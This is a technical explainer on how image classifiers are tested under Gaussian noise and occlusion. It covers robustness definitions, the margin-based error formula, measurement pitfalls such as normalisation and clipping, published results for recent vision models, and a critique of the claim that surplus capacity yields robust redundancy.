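# Image classifiers under Gaussian noise and occlusion: network size, redundancy and what corruption benchmarks measure

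## What the tests are for and the terms they use

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bicycle" or "toucan". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a large collection of labelled pictures called the training set. Developers usually judge them by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures, kept out of training, that the network labels correctly. Pictures in actual use are often of lower quality. Low light adds grain, a lens drifts out of focus, or a parked car hides half of the object. A network with high clean accuracy may then mistake a bicycle for a motorbike, an example given in *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

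A corruption is a change to the input, such as noise, blur or a covering patch, that nobody has designed to fool the model being tested. To test a classifier, researchers corrupt images with known labels and count how many it still classifies correctly. The results help people choose between classifiers for safety-critical work. Researchers also use them to support theories about why some networks classify corrupted images more accurately than others. According to one theory, a network with more capacity than its task requires stores information redundantly, and this redundancy protects it against noise and occlusion (the covering of part of an object).

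### Inside a classifier

A small example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of grey values, which the network takes as a list of 784 numbers. The network in Kanari's Oxford lecture *Neural Networks* (2025) passes these numbers through two hidden layers of 16 units each, then to an output layer of ten units, one per digit. A unit (many authors say "neuron") holds a single number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The network predicts the digit whose output unit has the highest activation.

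The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the error on the training set. Kanari's network has 784 × 16 + 16 parameters in the first hidden layer, 16 × 16 + 16 in the second and 16 × 10 + 10 in the output layer, for a total of 13,002. Width is the number of units in a layer, and the designer chooses it. Dive into Deep Learning's *Implementation of Multilayer Perceptrons* uses one hidden layer of 256 units for pictures of the same size, which gives 203,530 parameters. Widening a layer is therefore an easy way to make a network "larger". The convolutional networks common for photographs slide small filters across the picture, and the width of a layer is its number of channels, where a channel is the output of one filter.

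A hidden layer's representation of a picture is the set of activations the picture produces in that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the representation of a batch of pictures as a table with one row per picture and one column per unit. If two networks give different answers, their tables must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final classification layer. But two networks can also give the same answers from very different tables, so, as Klabunde and colleagues stress, matching answers don't show that the representations match. This matters for the theory about surplus capacity because redundancy is a property of the table, and accuracy measures only the answers. A layer is redundant to the degree that a subset of its units carries the same information as all of them.

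### What "overparameterised" means

Machine learning has no single agreed definition of "overparameterised", as Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) note in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* before listing several. Some authors call a network overparameterised if it has many more parameters than there are training examples. Others define the term by what the network can fit. *Tractability from overparametrization* (2021) calls a model overparameterised if some choice of its parameters brings the training error to zero.

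Both have known weaknesses. Gastpar and colleagues point out that, without the nonlinear function, a stack of several layers computes nothing that a single layer could not, yet the two can have very different parameter counts. *Over-parameterization* (2022) adds that anyone can inflate the number of examples with near-duplicates. It also objects to the zero-error criterion because a straight line that separates two clouds of points fits its training data perfectly, and it seems odd to call a line overparameterised. It proposes calling a model overparameterised if it can still reach near-zero training loss after losing some of its parameters. This comes closest to what "surplus capacity" suggests, which is having more parameters than an exact fit to the training set requires.

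Kumar (2025) uses "overparameterised" even more loosely in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, a study on MNIST. Kumar calls a network with 64 hidden units overparameterised and one with 24 "suitable", because the smaller one already separates 4s from 9s well. But both have more parameters than examples, because the 24-unit network has over 18,800 weights and all of MNIST contains fewer than 14,000 fours and nines. It is safer to read this as a comparison between a narrower and a wider network.

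### Average case and worst case

The standard definition of corruption robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their paper introduced ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted copies of photographs from the thousand-class ImageNet collection. They write it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

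In the formula, a picture x with true label y is drawn from the data distribution D and altered by a corruption c. P is the probability that the classifier f still returns y, and E averages this probability over the set C of corruptions. Corruption robustness is therefore an expected accuracy that depends on C, so two laboratories using different sets may rank the same classifiers in opposite orders without either having made a mistake. Ideally, each corruption would be weighted by how often it occurs in the world, but ImageNet-C weights its fifteen types equally.

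An adversarial perturbation is a small change that somebody searches for so that a particular model errs. Here one bad change is enough to count as failure. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, define robust accuracy as the probability that the classifier returns the clean picture's true label y under every perturbation δ in a permitted set S:

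$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \delta\in S\big)$$

S usually contains all changes below some size. (Hendrycks and Dietterich put the worst case outside the probability, which taken literally means a single δ for all pictures at once. The usual search, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, goes on around each picture separately.)

Suppose a classifier labels a picture correctly under 990 of 1,000 random draws of faint noise, all small enough to lie in S. Its average-case score on that picture is 99% and its worst-case score is zero. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses a measure between these two, the chance that a prediction stays the same under a random perturbation of limited size.

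A good score on one kind of robustness is weak evidence of the other. A classifier with high corruption robustness may still fail against an attacker, who needs only the ten bad draws. A guarantee against small perturbations does not cover fog or heavy noise, which change the pixels much more. Muthukumar and colleagues show a photograph of a rose hip under Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change of saturation, each of which shifts some pixel value by 240 of the 255 possible steps. The rose hip is still recognisable in all three, but a fourth change of the same maximum size turns the picture into one of a different class, so size alone does not determine whether the right answer has changed.

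Still, the two kinds of robustness are related. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested an adversarial defence that other researchers had already broken, and found that it made predictions much steadier under ordinary noise and blur.

### Correct predictions and stable ones

"Steadier" is a different thing from "more accurate". Besides corruption robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich define perturbation robustness, for small changes that nobody has aimed at the model:

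$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim \mathcal{E}}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here ε is a perturbation from a set 𝓔. The comparison no longer uses the true label y, and only tests whether the classifier gives the same answer on the altered picture as on the clean one. A classifier that returns "toucan" for every picture gets a perfect score, though it is right on only one in a thousand of ImageNet's test photographs, which cover a thousand classes equally. A network may also mistake a bicycle for a motorbike on the clean picture and at every level of noise. That prediction is completely stable but adds nothing to accuracy under corruption.

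A real network can also be more accurate than another on corrupted pictures without being more stable under small perturbations. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, the older VGG networks made more errors on corrupted pictures than the later ResNets, but their predictions were sometimes as stable or more stable under small perturbations. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations, to one VGG network made it more accurate under corruption but less stable under perturbation.

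Stability can be a fault when corruption changes the true label. Tests of corruption robustness assume that it does not, as Yang and colleagues state explicitly, but occlusion can break this assumption. If the top of a handwritten 9 is covered, what is left may be a clear 4. A classifier that still answers "9" is stable but may no longer be right. Muthukumar and colleagues note that their robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness, because it compares each answer with the label of the clean picture. They add that demanding too much stability forces wrong answers wherever the true label does change.

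Whether a representation is stable is a separate question. Yang and colleagues call an internal feature robust if it changes little when the input is corrupted, and they note that this definition does not take predictions into account. A unit that outputs zero for every image would meet this definition but be useless.

### The claim and the three questions in it

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the larger members of two network families made fewer errors on ImageNet-C than the smaller ones. They wrote that "more representations, more redundancy, and more capacity" "apparently" let these massive models operate more stably on corrupted inputs. Their caution is warranted because they measured the networks' errors and how often their predictions flipped, and redundancy is an interpretation of those results. The larger networks were also better on clean pictures, and elsewhere in the paper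 they attributed most of an earlier generation's gains under corruption to better accuracy in general.

Kumar goes further and makes a claim about the network's internal representations. Wider networks scored higher on noisy and partly covered digits, which Kumar takes to suggest that the excess capacity went into a "more redundant and resilient representation". The study concludes that overparameterised networks often rely on redundancy and seem essential for learning internal representations that stay stable under noise or corruption. The evidence for this is weaker than the wording implies. The direct evidence of redundancy is that Kumar could delete most of a trained network's weights with little loss of performance. The plots of hidden activations compare one 24-unit network before and after that deletion, so they don't show how corrupted images affect the activations.

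Both versions conflate three questions that need separate tests: whether the larger network is more accurate under corruption, whether its representation is redundant, and whether that redundancy makes it more accurate.

Accuracy under corruption is the easiest to check. The experimenter trains networks of several sizes, corrupts the same test pictures for all of them and compares the scores. Testing for redundancy requires no corrupted pictures, but the experimenter has to record a layer's activations and measure how much of their information remains in a subset of the units. Even if larger networks proved both more accurate under corruption and more redundant, this would not show that the redundancy caused the accuracy. A wider network might do better under noise because its extra units detect additional features of the object, which is nearly the opposite of redundancy.

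Redundancy alone does not make a network robust. Suppose a trained network has 24 hidden units, and each is copied along with its incoming weights and bias. If the outgoing weights of the originals and copies are then halved, the new network has 48 units, but the copies carry no information that the originals lack. Its output is identical to the old network's for every picture, clean or corrupted, because each copy receives the same pixels as its original and makes the same errors. Redundancy could help if different units drew the same information from different parts of the picture, since a patch over one part would leave some of them unaffected. Whether training produces this kind of redundancy has to be tested by experiment.

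Testing whether redundancy has a causal effect requires an intervention, and Yang and colleagues provide a useful example. They took a trained ResNet-18 and scored each unit in its first stage by how much its output changed under a corruption, relative to how much the picture had changed. They then kept either the steadier half of the units or the less steady half, set the rest to zero, fitted a new linear output layer on clean pictures, and measured how far accuracy fell from clean to corrupted pictures. It fell less with the steadier half, and this advantage held across fifteen corruption types. A smaller fall is an improvement only if clean accuracy has not dropped too, since a poor classifier has less accuracy to lose, so both figures need reporting. The experiment manipulated the steadiness of units, so a similar test of redundancy would have to remove the overlap between units while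 holding the network's width and clean accuracy fixed.

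## Testing a classifier with Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise moves every value in a picture up or down by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. It roughly imitates the electronic noise of a camera sensor. Its one setting is the standard deviation σ, the typical size of the change. Its effect is unusually easy to calculate. For a simple classifier, the error rate on a picture depends only on σ and the picture's margin, which is the distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently.

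### The procedure

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The experimenter chooses σ, draws a separate random number for each value, adds it, and clips the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon,\,0,\,1),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

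The I means that the noise values are independent and have the same variance. The classifier labels x′, and the experimenter compares that label with the true one. Repeating this over the whole test set, with several new noise samples per picture, gives one accuracy figure for that σ. Measuring accuracy at other values of σ gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy, where σ is 0.

ImageNet-C samples this curve at five points. In the yamle software library's copy of its code, σ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for severities 1 to 5. For images at most 32 pixels wide, the values range from 0.04 to 0.10. Severity 5 on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, is therefore weaker noise than severity 2 on ImageNet.

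With 10,000 test pictures, one random draw of noise per picture is enough to estimate average accuracy to within about one percentage point. Estimating the error rate on a single picture takes far more draws. If a classifier errs on 1% of noisy versions of a picture, 1,000 draws will produce ten errors, give or take three.

### Choices that change the result

The size of a published σ depends on the pixel scale, so the scale is the first thing to check. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), which studies errors in vision-language models, adds noise with a standard deviation of 25 on the 0–255 scale, which equals 0.098 on the scale used here. It also blurs, compresses and shrinks the same pictures, so the resulting errors can't be attributed to noise alone. Other papers give the variance, σ², instead. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that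 noise of variance 3 to 23 hardly affected their system for locating forged regions in photographs. Those figures only make sense on the 0–255 scale, where a variance of 23 means a σ of 4.8. That equals 0.019 on the scale used here, less than a quarter of ImageNet-C's mildest level.

The effect of a given noise level also depends on whether the noise is added before or after input normalisation. Before the first layer, most pipelines subtract a constant from each colour channel and divide by another, often about 0.225. Noise with σ = 0.1 added before this step becomes 0.44 after it, while noise with σ = 0.1 added afterwards corresponds to only 0.02 on the original picture. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) reports that an ordinarily trained ViT-Base network scored 69.13% at σ = 0.2 and 35.02% at σ = 1.0, the strongest noise it used. Noise with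 σ = 1.0 would obscure the picture if added to pixels between 0 and 1, but if added after normalisation it would amount to about 0.22 on the pixel scale, between severities 3 and 4 of ImageNet-C. Readers need to know which scale was used before they can compare these scores with other results. Normalisation also moves the clipping limits to roughly −2.1 and 2.6, so clipping normalised values to 0 and 1 destroys much of the picture.

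Shrinking a noisy image weakens the noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, calculate that going from 384 to 224 pixels a side leaves about 34% of the noise variance, which reduces σ to 58% of its original value. Testers should therefore add noise after resizing the image to the network's input size, unless they want to imitate a noisy camera followed by resizing.

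Clipping matters most for images that are nearly all black or white. At a black pixel, half of the noise draws are negative, and clipping resets them to black. The clipped noise has a standard deviation of only 0.58σ and brightens the pixel by 0.40σ on average. A handwritten digit from MNIST, which is mostly black, therefore gets a greyer background and less grain than unclipped noise would give it. On a white page, the background darkens instead. Clipping barely affects a mid-grey pixel at σ = 0.1, but at σ = 0.38 about 19% of draws exceed the limits. The same σ therefore has different effects on different datasets, so it helps to measure how much the images actually changed.

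The ImageNet-C code draws noise separately for each colour channel, which produces coloured specks. Drawing one number per pixel and adding it to all three channels produces grey grain instead. If a classifier uses only the average of the three channels, coloured noise of strength σ shrinks to 0.58σ because the three draws partly cancel, while grey noise keeps its full strength. Grey noise cancels out of the differences between channels, so a classifier that relies on those differences is affected more by coloured noise.

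Real sensors add noise that depends on the signal. Photons arrive at random, and the variance of their count equals its mean, so bright areas fluctuate more in absolute terms and dark areas more in proportion to their brightness. ImageNet-C includes this shot noise as a separate corruption. Gaussian noise with a single σ for the whole picture is closer to a sensor's readout and thermal noise. Kim and colleagues point to a standard way to convert photon counts y, 2√(y + 3/8), which makes the standard deviation roughly 1 at every brightness. Methods designed for Gaussian noise can then be used. Some experimenters draw noise from a uniform distribution between −a and a instead of a Gaussian. Its standard deviation is a/√3, which should equal σ when comparing the two.

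The file format of the test images can also change a classifier's score. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network trained on noisy pictures. It scored 57% on ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise when they computed the noise in memory, but 10% on the published files, which hold the same corruption after JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference. The benchmark's instructions, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, state a strong preference for the files because everyone then tests on identical pictures. That is a good reason to use them, but the resulting score measures the effect of noise and compression together.

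### From margin to error rate

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a flat boundary between them. It computes the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights scaled to length 1, and answers "bicycle" if the score is positive. With this scaling, the score equals the distance from the boundary, so a bicycle with margin m scores m. Noise changes the score to m + w·ε. The added term is a weighted sum of independent normal draws. It is therefore normal as well, with mean 0 and variance

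$$\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2+\dots+w_n^2)=\sigma^2$$

since the squared weights add up to 1. The label flips when this term falls below −m:

$$P(\text{flip})=P(w\cdot\varepsilon<-m)=\Phi(-m/\sigma)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw lies below z. For a margin of 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the probability that noise flips the prediction is Φ(−0.2/0.1) = Φ(−2), about 2.3%. Doubling σ to 0.2 raises it to Φ(−1), about 15.9%, which means about seven times as many errors. As σ grows, the probability approaches 50%.

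The result doesn't depend on the number of pixel values n, which is surprising given how large the noise is. At σ = 0.1, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour picture has a length of about σ√n = 0.1 × 388, or 39. This is nearly 200 times the margin of 0.2, yet the label stays the same in 97.7% of draws. Almost all of the noise is parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the score. The component towards the boundary has a typical size of σ, which is only 0.1.

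Accuracy on a test set averages this probability over pictures with different margins, so accuracy at a single noise level can't show how the margins vary. Suppose half the pictures have a margin of 0.1 and half have a margin of 0.5. At σ = 0.2, the average error is 15.7%, almost the same as if every picture had a margin of 0.2. At σ = 0.1, the mixed set has an error of 7.9%, while the set with equal margins has an error of 2.3%. Plotting the whole curve is useful because it can reveal such differences.

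According to the formula, a wider network may make fewer errors in noise simply because its boundary lies farther from the pictures. The noise curve alone can't show whether redundancy caused the greater distance.

### Where the formula fails

Real networks have curved boundaries, which can make the formula's estimate of the error rate too low or too high. Suppose a classifier gives the right label only inside a ball of radius 0.2 around the picture. The margin is still 0.2, but noise of length 39 almost always pushes the picture out of the ball, so the error rate is near 100% instead of 2.3%. If the only errors instead lie in a small pocket whose edge is 0.2 away, the noisy picture almost never lands in it, and the error rate is close to zero.

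*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyses how far a picture must move in a random direction before its label changes. For a flat boundary, the distance is of the order of √n times the margin, where n is the number of values in the picture. The paper proves that the same scaling holds for a curved boundary if a ball of radius at least 5n times the margin fits against it on both sides. With a margin of 0.2 and 150,528 values, that radius is about 150,000, while the space of valid pictures measures only 388 from corner to corner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and any boundary that meets it is flat for practical purposes.

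The case for real networks therefore rests on measurement. Fawzi and colleagues tested a small network, LeNet, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger VGG networks on ImageNet. They chose k random directions and searched all combinations of them for the smallest change that altered the label. Theory predicts that this change has a length of √(n/k) times the margin. Even when k was a hundredth of n, the measured lengths averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the prediction. The agreement is impressive, but on ImageNet the search still covered about 1,500 directions, so it tested mostly random noise with an adversarial element rather than pure Gaussian noise.

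Having many classes complicates the calculation further, because each rival class has its own boundary and a picture can be far from one and close to another. Fawzi and colleagues found strong curvature mainly where several boundaries meet. The formula also fails when the noise is clipped, because clipped noise no longer has mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

### Why errors in noise imply adversarial examples nearby

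Read backwards, the formula turns an error rate into a distance. If a flat classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture, its margin there is

$$m=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ. Ford and colleagues work through a case with 1% errors at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 picture, with its 3,072 values, lies at a distance of 5.54, more than twenty times as far. Anyone who finds rare errors by adding heavy random noise should therefore expect an adversarial perturbation that is much smaller, since an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that matters.

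To see whether real networks behave this way, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test picture. They then searched for the closest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the picture in whatever direction most increases the network's error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results lay close to the flat-boundary line. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the poodle region is 0.246 away, and the search found it at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away, so the error rate for one wrong class under noise reveals little about how close the others are.

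For noisy pictures, unlike clean ones, the link between error rate and distance to the nearest error is a theorem that holds for any boundary shape. If a share μ (below one half) of the noisy copies are errors, then at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Only a flat boundary achieves the largest possible distance. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, half of the noisy pictures are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network. For the median distance to exceed 5 at σ = 0.6, the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low for any random test to confirm.

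Ford and colleagues use accuracy in Gaussian noise to check claimed adversarial defences. They tested several ImageNet defences that others had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check takes little compute and would have shown early on that these defences were weak.

It can fail. They also tested an MNIST network that had been trained on adversarial examples and withstood small perturbations. At σ = 0.3 it classified 78.2% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The network had apparently learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white, which cancels small changes and makes the boundary far from flat.

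Ordinary test errors and adversarial examples may not be equally excusable. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors clustered near this boundary, on pictures that people also find hard. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, though training on noise removed most of them. A picture can therefore have a small margin without being ambiguous.

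### Which frequencies a model is sensitive to

A margin is only a distance. It gives no idea what sort of pattern carries a picture over the boundary. For that, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, use a Fourier heat map. Fourier analysis breaks a picture down into striped wave patterns, from broad bands (low frequencies) to fine stripes (high frequencies). The test adds one such pattern at a time:

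$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here U is the pattern with frequency (i, j), scaled to length 1; v is the length of the change; and r is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each colour channel. The colour of each cell in the map shows the error rate over many pictures. The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the map and the highest are at the edges.

Yin and colleagues set the pattern length v to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. If these lengths apply to each channel, pixel values typically change by 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on ImageNet, so the ImageNet patterns are slightly weaker than severity 1 Gaussian noise. Networks with ordinary training still made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, and some single patterns brought ImageNet accuracy below 30%. This fits the geometry of the flat boundary, because a stripe pattern puts its whole length into one direction instead of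 spreading it evenly over every direction as white noise does. For some patterns, that direction points largely towards a boundary.

Another of their experiments helps explain why fine stripes matter so much. They trained and tested networks on pictures containing only high frequencies. People could see almost nothing in these pictures, but the networks still reached over 50% accuracy on ImageNet, so networks evidently learn to use fine detail that people ignore. Gaussian noise swamps this detail because it has equal energy at all frequencies, whereas photographs have most of their energy in the low ones. Training on noise makes a network rely more on low frequencies, and its heat map improves at the edges and worsens slightly at the centre.

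Researchers have used variants of the test for narrower questions. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) also maps how much the first layer's output changes, which shows whether the sensitivity is already present there. Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, repeat the test at lengths of 3, 4 and 6 and subtract the map of a full network from that of a pruned one. The resulting difference map is convenient for comparing networks of different sizes.

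A network's heat map doesn't predict its accuracy on every corruption with the same frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same frequency content as the fog in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C fog images fell, from 74% to 46% at the highest severity. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but needs the low ones, which contain most of the image content. Fog also reduces contrast, an effect that added noise doesn't imitate.

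### Results for recent models

Kim and colleagues ran the largest recent noise test, on 1,174 pretrained networks. For ImageNet, they drew σ between 0.20 and 0.44, a range from just above severity 3 to beyond severity 5. The first three rows below come from that test and cover vision transformers (ViTs), networks that cut the picture into square patches and process them together. The other rows come from *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), which tested two 2025 vision-language models on bird species using salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a given share of pixels black or white.

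| Model | Noise | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, 224 px | Gaussian, σ 0.20–0.44 | 84.5 | 71.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 224 px | Gaussian, σ 0.20–0.44 | 85.9 | 70.8 |
| ViT-SO150M/16, 256 px | Gaussian, σ 0.20–0.44 | 86.7 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, linear classifier | salt-and-pepper, 15% | 85.6 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, multiple choice | salt-and-pepper, 15% | 74.0 | 65.6 |
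| InternVL3, linear classifier | salt-and-pepper, 15% | 69.4 | 56.3 |
| InternVL3, multiple choice | salt-and-pepper, 15% | 61.2 | 59.5 |

Yin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on clean ImageNet images and 44.9% under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities. The transformers did much better under noise, even though the noise they faced was mostly stronger, but they also started from higher clean accuracy.

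In the vision-language rows, the loss of accuracy depends heavily on how the answer is extracted. InternVL3 lost 13 points when a linear classifier was applied to its features, but under 2 when the model answered multiple-choice questions about the same birds. On aircraft types, Qwen2.5-VL lost more on multiple choice (11 points) than with the linear classifier (5 points). Noise can also bias a model towards one answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested several such models with yes-or-no questions about pictures of simple objects. As the noise increased, the models switched from "yes" to "no", and accuracy fell towards zero, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Gaussian noise did more damage than motion blur or glass-like distortion, and it affected Qwen3-VL-8B most.

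Other recent results are harder to use here. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models it compares, but that score averages over all the corruptions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) includes Gaussian noise but measures how much a model's internal features change rather than its accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also looked for design choices that help, and judged each network by how many places it rose in the accuracy ranking once they added noise, a measure that can mislead. A ViT-B with 32-pixel patches rose 506 places and its counterpart with 16-pixel patches rose 375, which they count as evidence for large patches. But the two networks lost nearly the same amount of accuracy, the first falling from 74.9% to 58.4% and the second from 79.2% to 62.2%, and the one with small patches was still more accurate in noise. Their finding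 that lower resolution helps is better supported. One small ViT scored 40.3% in noise at 224 pixels and only 30.5% at 384, despite higher clean accuracy at 384. Part of their explanation is that shrinking the picture averages noise away, in which case some of the robustness comes from the resizing and not from the network.

They trace the weakness of CLIP networks, which learn from captioned pictures, to the normalisation constants. CLIP divides pixel values by about 0.26, while many other ViTs divide by 0.5, so the same noise reaches the network up to 1.91 times as strong. Switching to 0.5 before fine-tuning one CLIP network on pet breeds raised its accuracy on noisy images from 54.0% to 75.6%. The explanation seems incomplete, because dividing by a larger number weakens the image signal as much as the noise. The benefit presumably comes from how the pretrained weights respond to fainter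 input.

The pooling result has the clearest mechanism. A pooling layer replaces each small window of values with their average or maximum. Averaging four values with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ cuts the noise variance to a quarter. Taking the maximum favours values that the noise has raised, so if the four true values are equal, the result is too high by 1.03σ on average. In ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch, replacing maximum with average pooling in the first stage raised accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for birds.

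Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces noise because the pixels show nearly the same thing while their noise is independent. Surplus units could help a network in the same way, but only if their noise differs. Two first-layer units with weight vectors w and u receive noise whose covariance is σ²(w·u). If one unit is a copy of the other, the noise is identical and averaging removes none of it. If the weight vectors are orthogonal, the noise is uncorrelated, and averaging two equally strong signals halves the noise variance. An experimenter can check how correlated the noise is from a trained network's weights, without adding noise to any images.

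## Testing a classifier with occlusion

None of ImageNet-C's corruptions covers part of the image with a patch. Snow and frost come closest, but both spread over the whole picture. Some newer benchmarks cover objects; LAION-C, for example, uses stickers and geometric shapes. But most researchers build their own occlusion tests, and their results depend heavily on how they cover the object.

### Covering part of an object

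The experimenter chooses a set of pixels M, called the mask, overwrites them, and checks whether the classifier still returns the right label. The natural measure of severity is the share of the object that the mask hides:

$$s=\frac{|M\cap O|}{|O|}$$

where O is the set of pixels that belong to the object. Many papers give the share of the whole image instead, because that requires no outline of the object. The two can be far apart. If a bird fills a tenth of a photograph, a patch over a tenth of the photograph may hide all of the bird or none of it.

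The mask's position matters for the same reason. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) covered random parts of each picture, then mainly the foreground, then mainly the background, using a separate network to tell the two apart. They point out that a tenth of the pixels may hold half of the foreground information. Random masks need several draws per picture, and every classifier should get the same masks so that lucky placement doesn't favour one of them. Masks that follow an object's outline can make the test misleading, because the silhouette they leave may reveal what the object is.

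The covered area can be filled with black, the dataset's average colour, random noise, a texture or a cut-out of another object. As with noise, the result depends on whether the change comes before or after input normalisation, so two papers that both "set pixels to zero" may have run different tests. A pixel set to zero before normalisation is black, but one set to zero afterwards has the dataset's average colour, usually a dull grey.

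The same coverage can also come from one solid block or from thousands of specks. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) measures this difference by "diffuseness", the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluders themselves. A checkerboard with squares k pixels wide hides half the picture whatever the value of k, but its diffuseness is 1/k if only the four adjacent pixels count as neighbours. Diffuseness therefore falls from 1 for single-pixel squares to 0.06 for 16-pixel squares.

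### A 7 by 7 patch on a handwritten digit

On MNIST, a 7 by 7 patch covers 49 of the 784 pixels, or 6.25% of the picture. It has 22 × 22 = 484 possible positions, and many of them miss the digit. If the digit is an upright, centered 1 that is 3 pixels wide, the patch touches it at only 9 of the 22 horizontal positions, so 59% of random patches cover only background. If the fill is black, like MNIST's background, those patches don't change the picture, and accuracy under occlusion on those pictures is the same as clean accuracy.

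At other positions, the patch does far more damage, though it still covers only 6.25% of the image. The stroke that closes the loop of a 9 is often short enough for the patch to hide, which leaves a 4. If the patch is black, nothing in the image shows that a stroke is missing, but the test still counts "4" as an error.

A grey patch shows where the hidden part lies, so a viewer knows that the digit could be a 4 or a 9. If both are equally likely, no classifier can expect to be right on more than half of such pictures. A white patch can be mistaken for a thick stroke and make a 4 look like a 9. Even a perfect model would make some errors with any of these fills.

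A tester can have a few people label a sample of the covered digits, then separately report the network's errors on the digits that people also misread. It also helps to plot accuracy against the share of the digit's bright pixels that each patch hides. Pictures that the patch leaves unchanged or makes impossible to identify reduce the measured difference between networks in any comparison, including Kumar's comparison of wide and narrow networks on partly covered digits.

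### Missing evidence and added edges

A patch on a photograph hides part of the object and adds straight edges, corners and a block of colour. A classifier may fail because too little of the object is visible, or because the additions resemble another class. Researchers often treat these artefacts as negligible when they analyse models, and *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* finds that this biases existing measures of occlusion robustness.

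The second effect can be the larger one. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. As more squares went black, the predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. They changed quickly even when the least important parts of the picture were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, they were largely unrelated to its content.

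To measure the effect of missing evidence alone, the experimenter has to remove pixels without replacing them. This is possible with a vision transformer (ViT), which turns each square of the picture into a token, a list of numbers that describes the square and its position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the experimenter can delete those of the hidden squares. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small ViT, it usually kept its original answer or moved to a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast between ViTs and a ResNet-50. Pixels can't be deleted this way in a convolutional network, because its filters slide over a complete grid and every position must hold a value.

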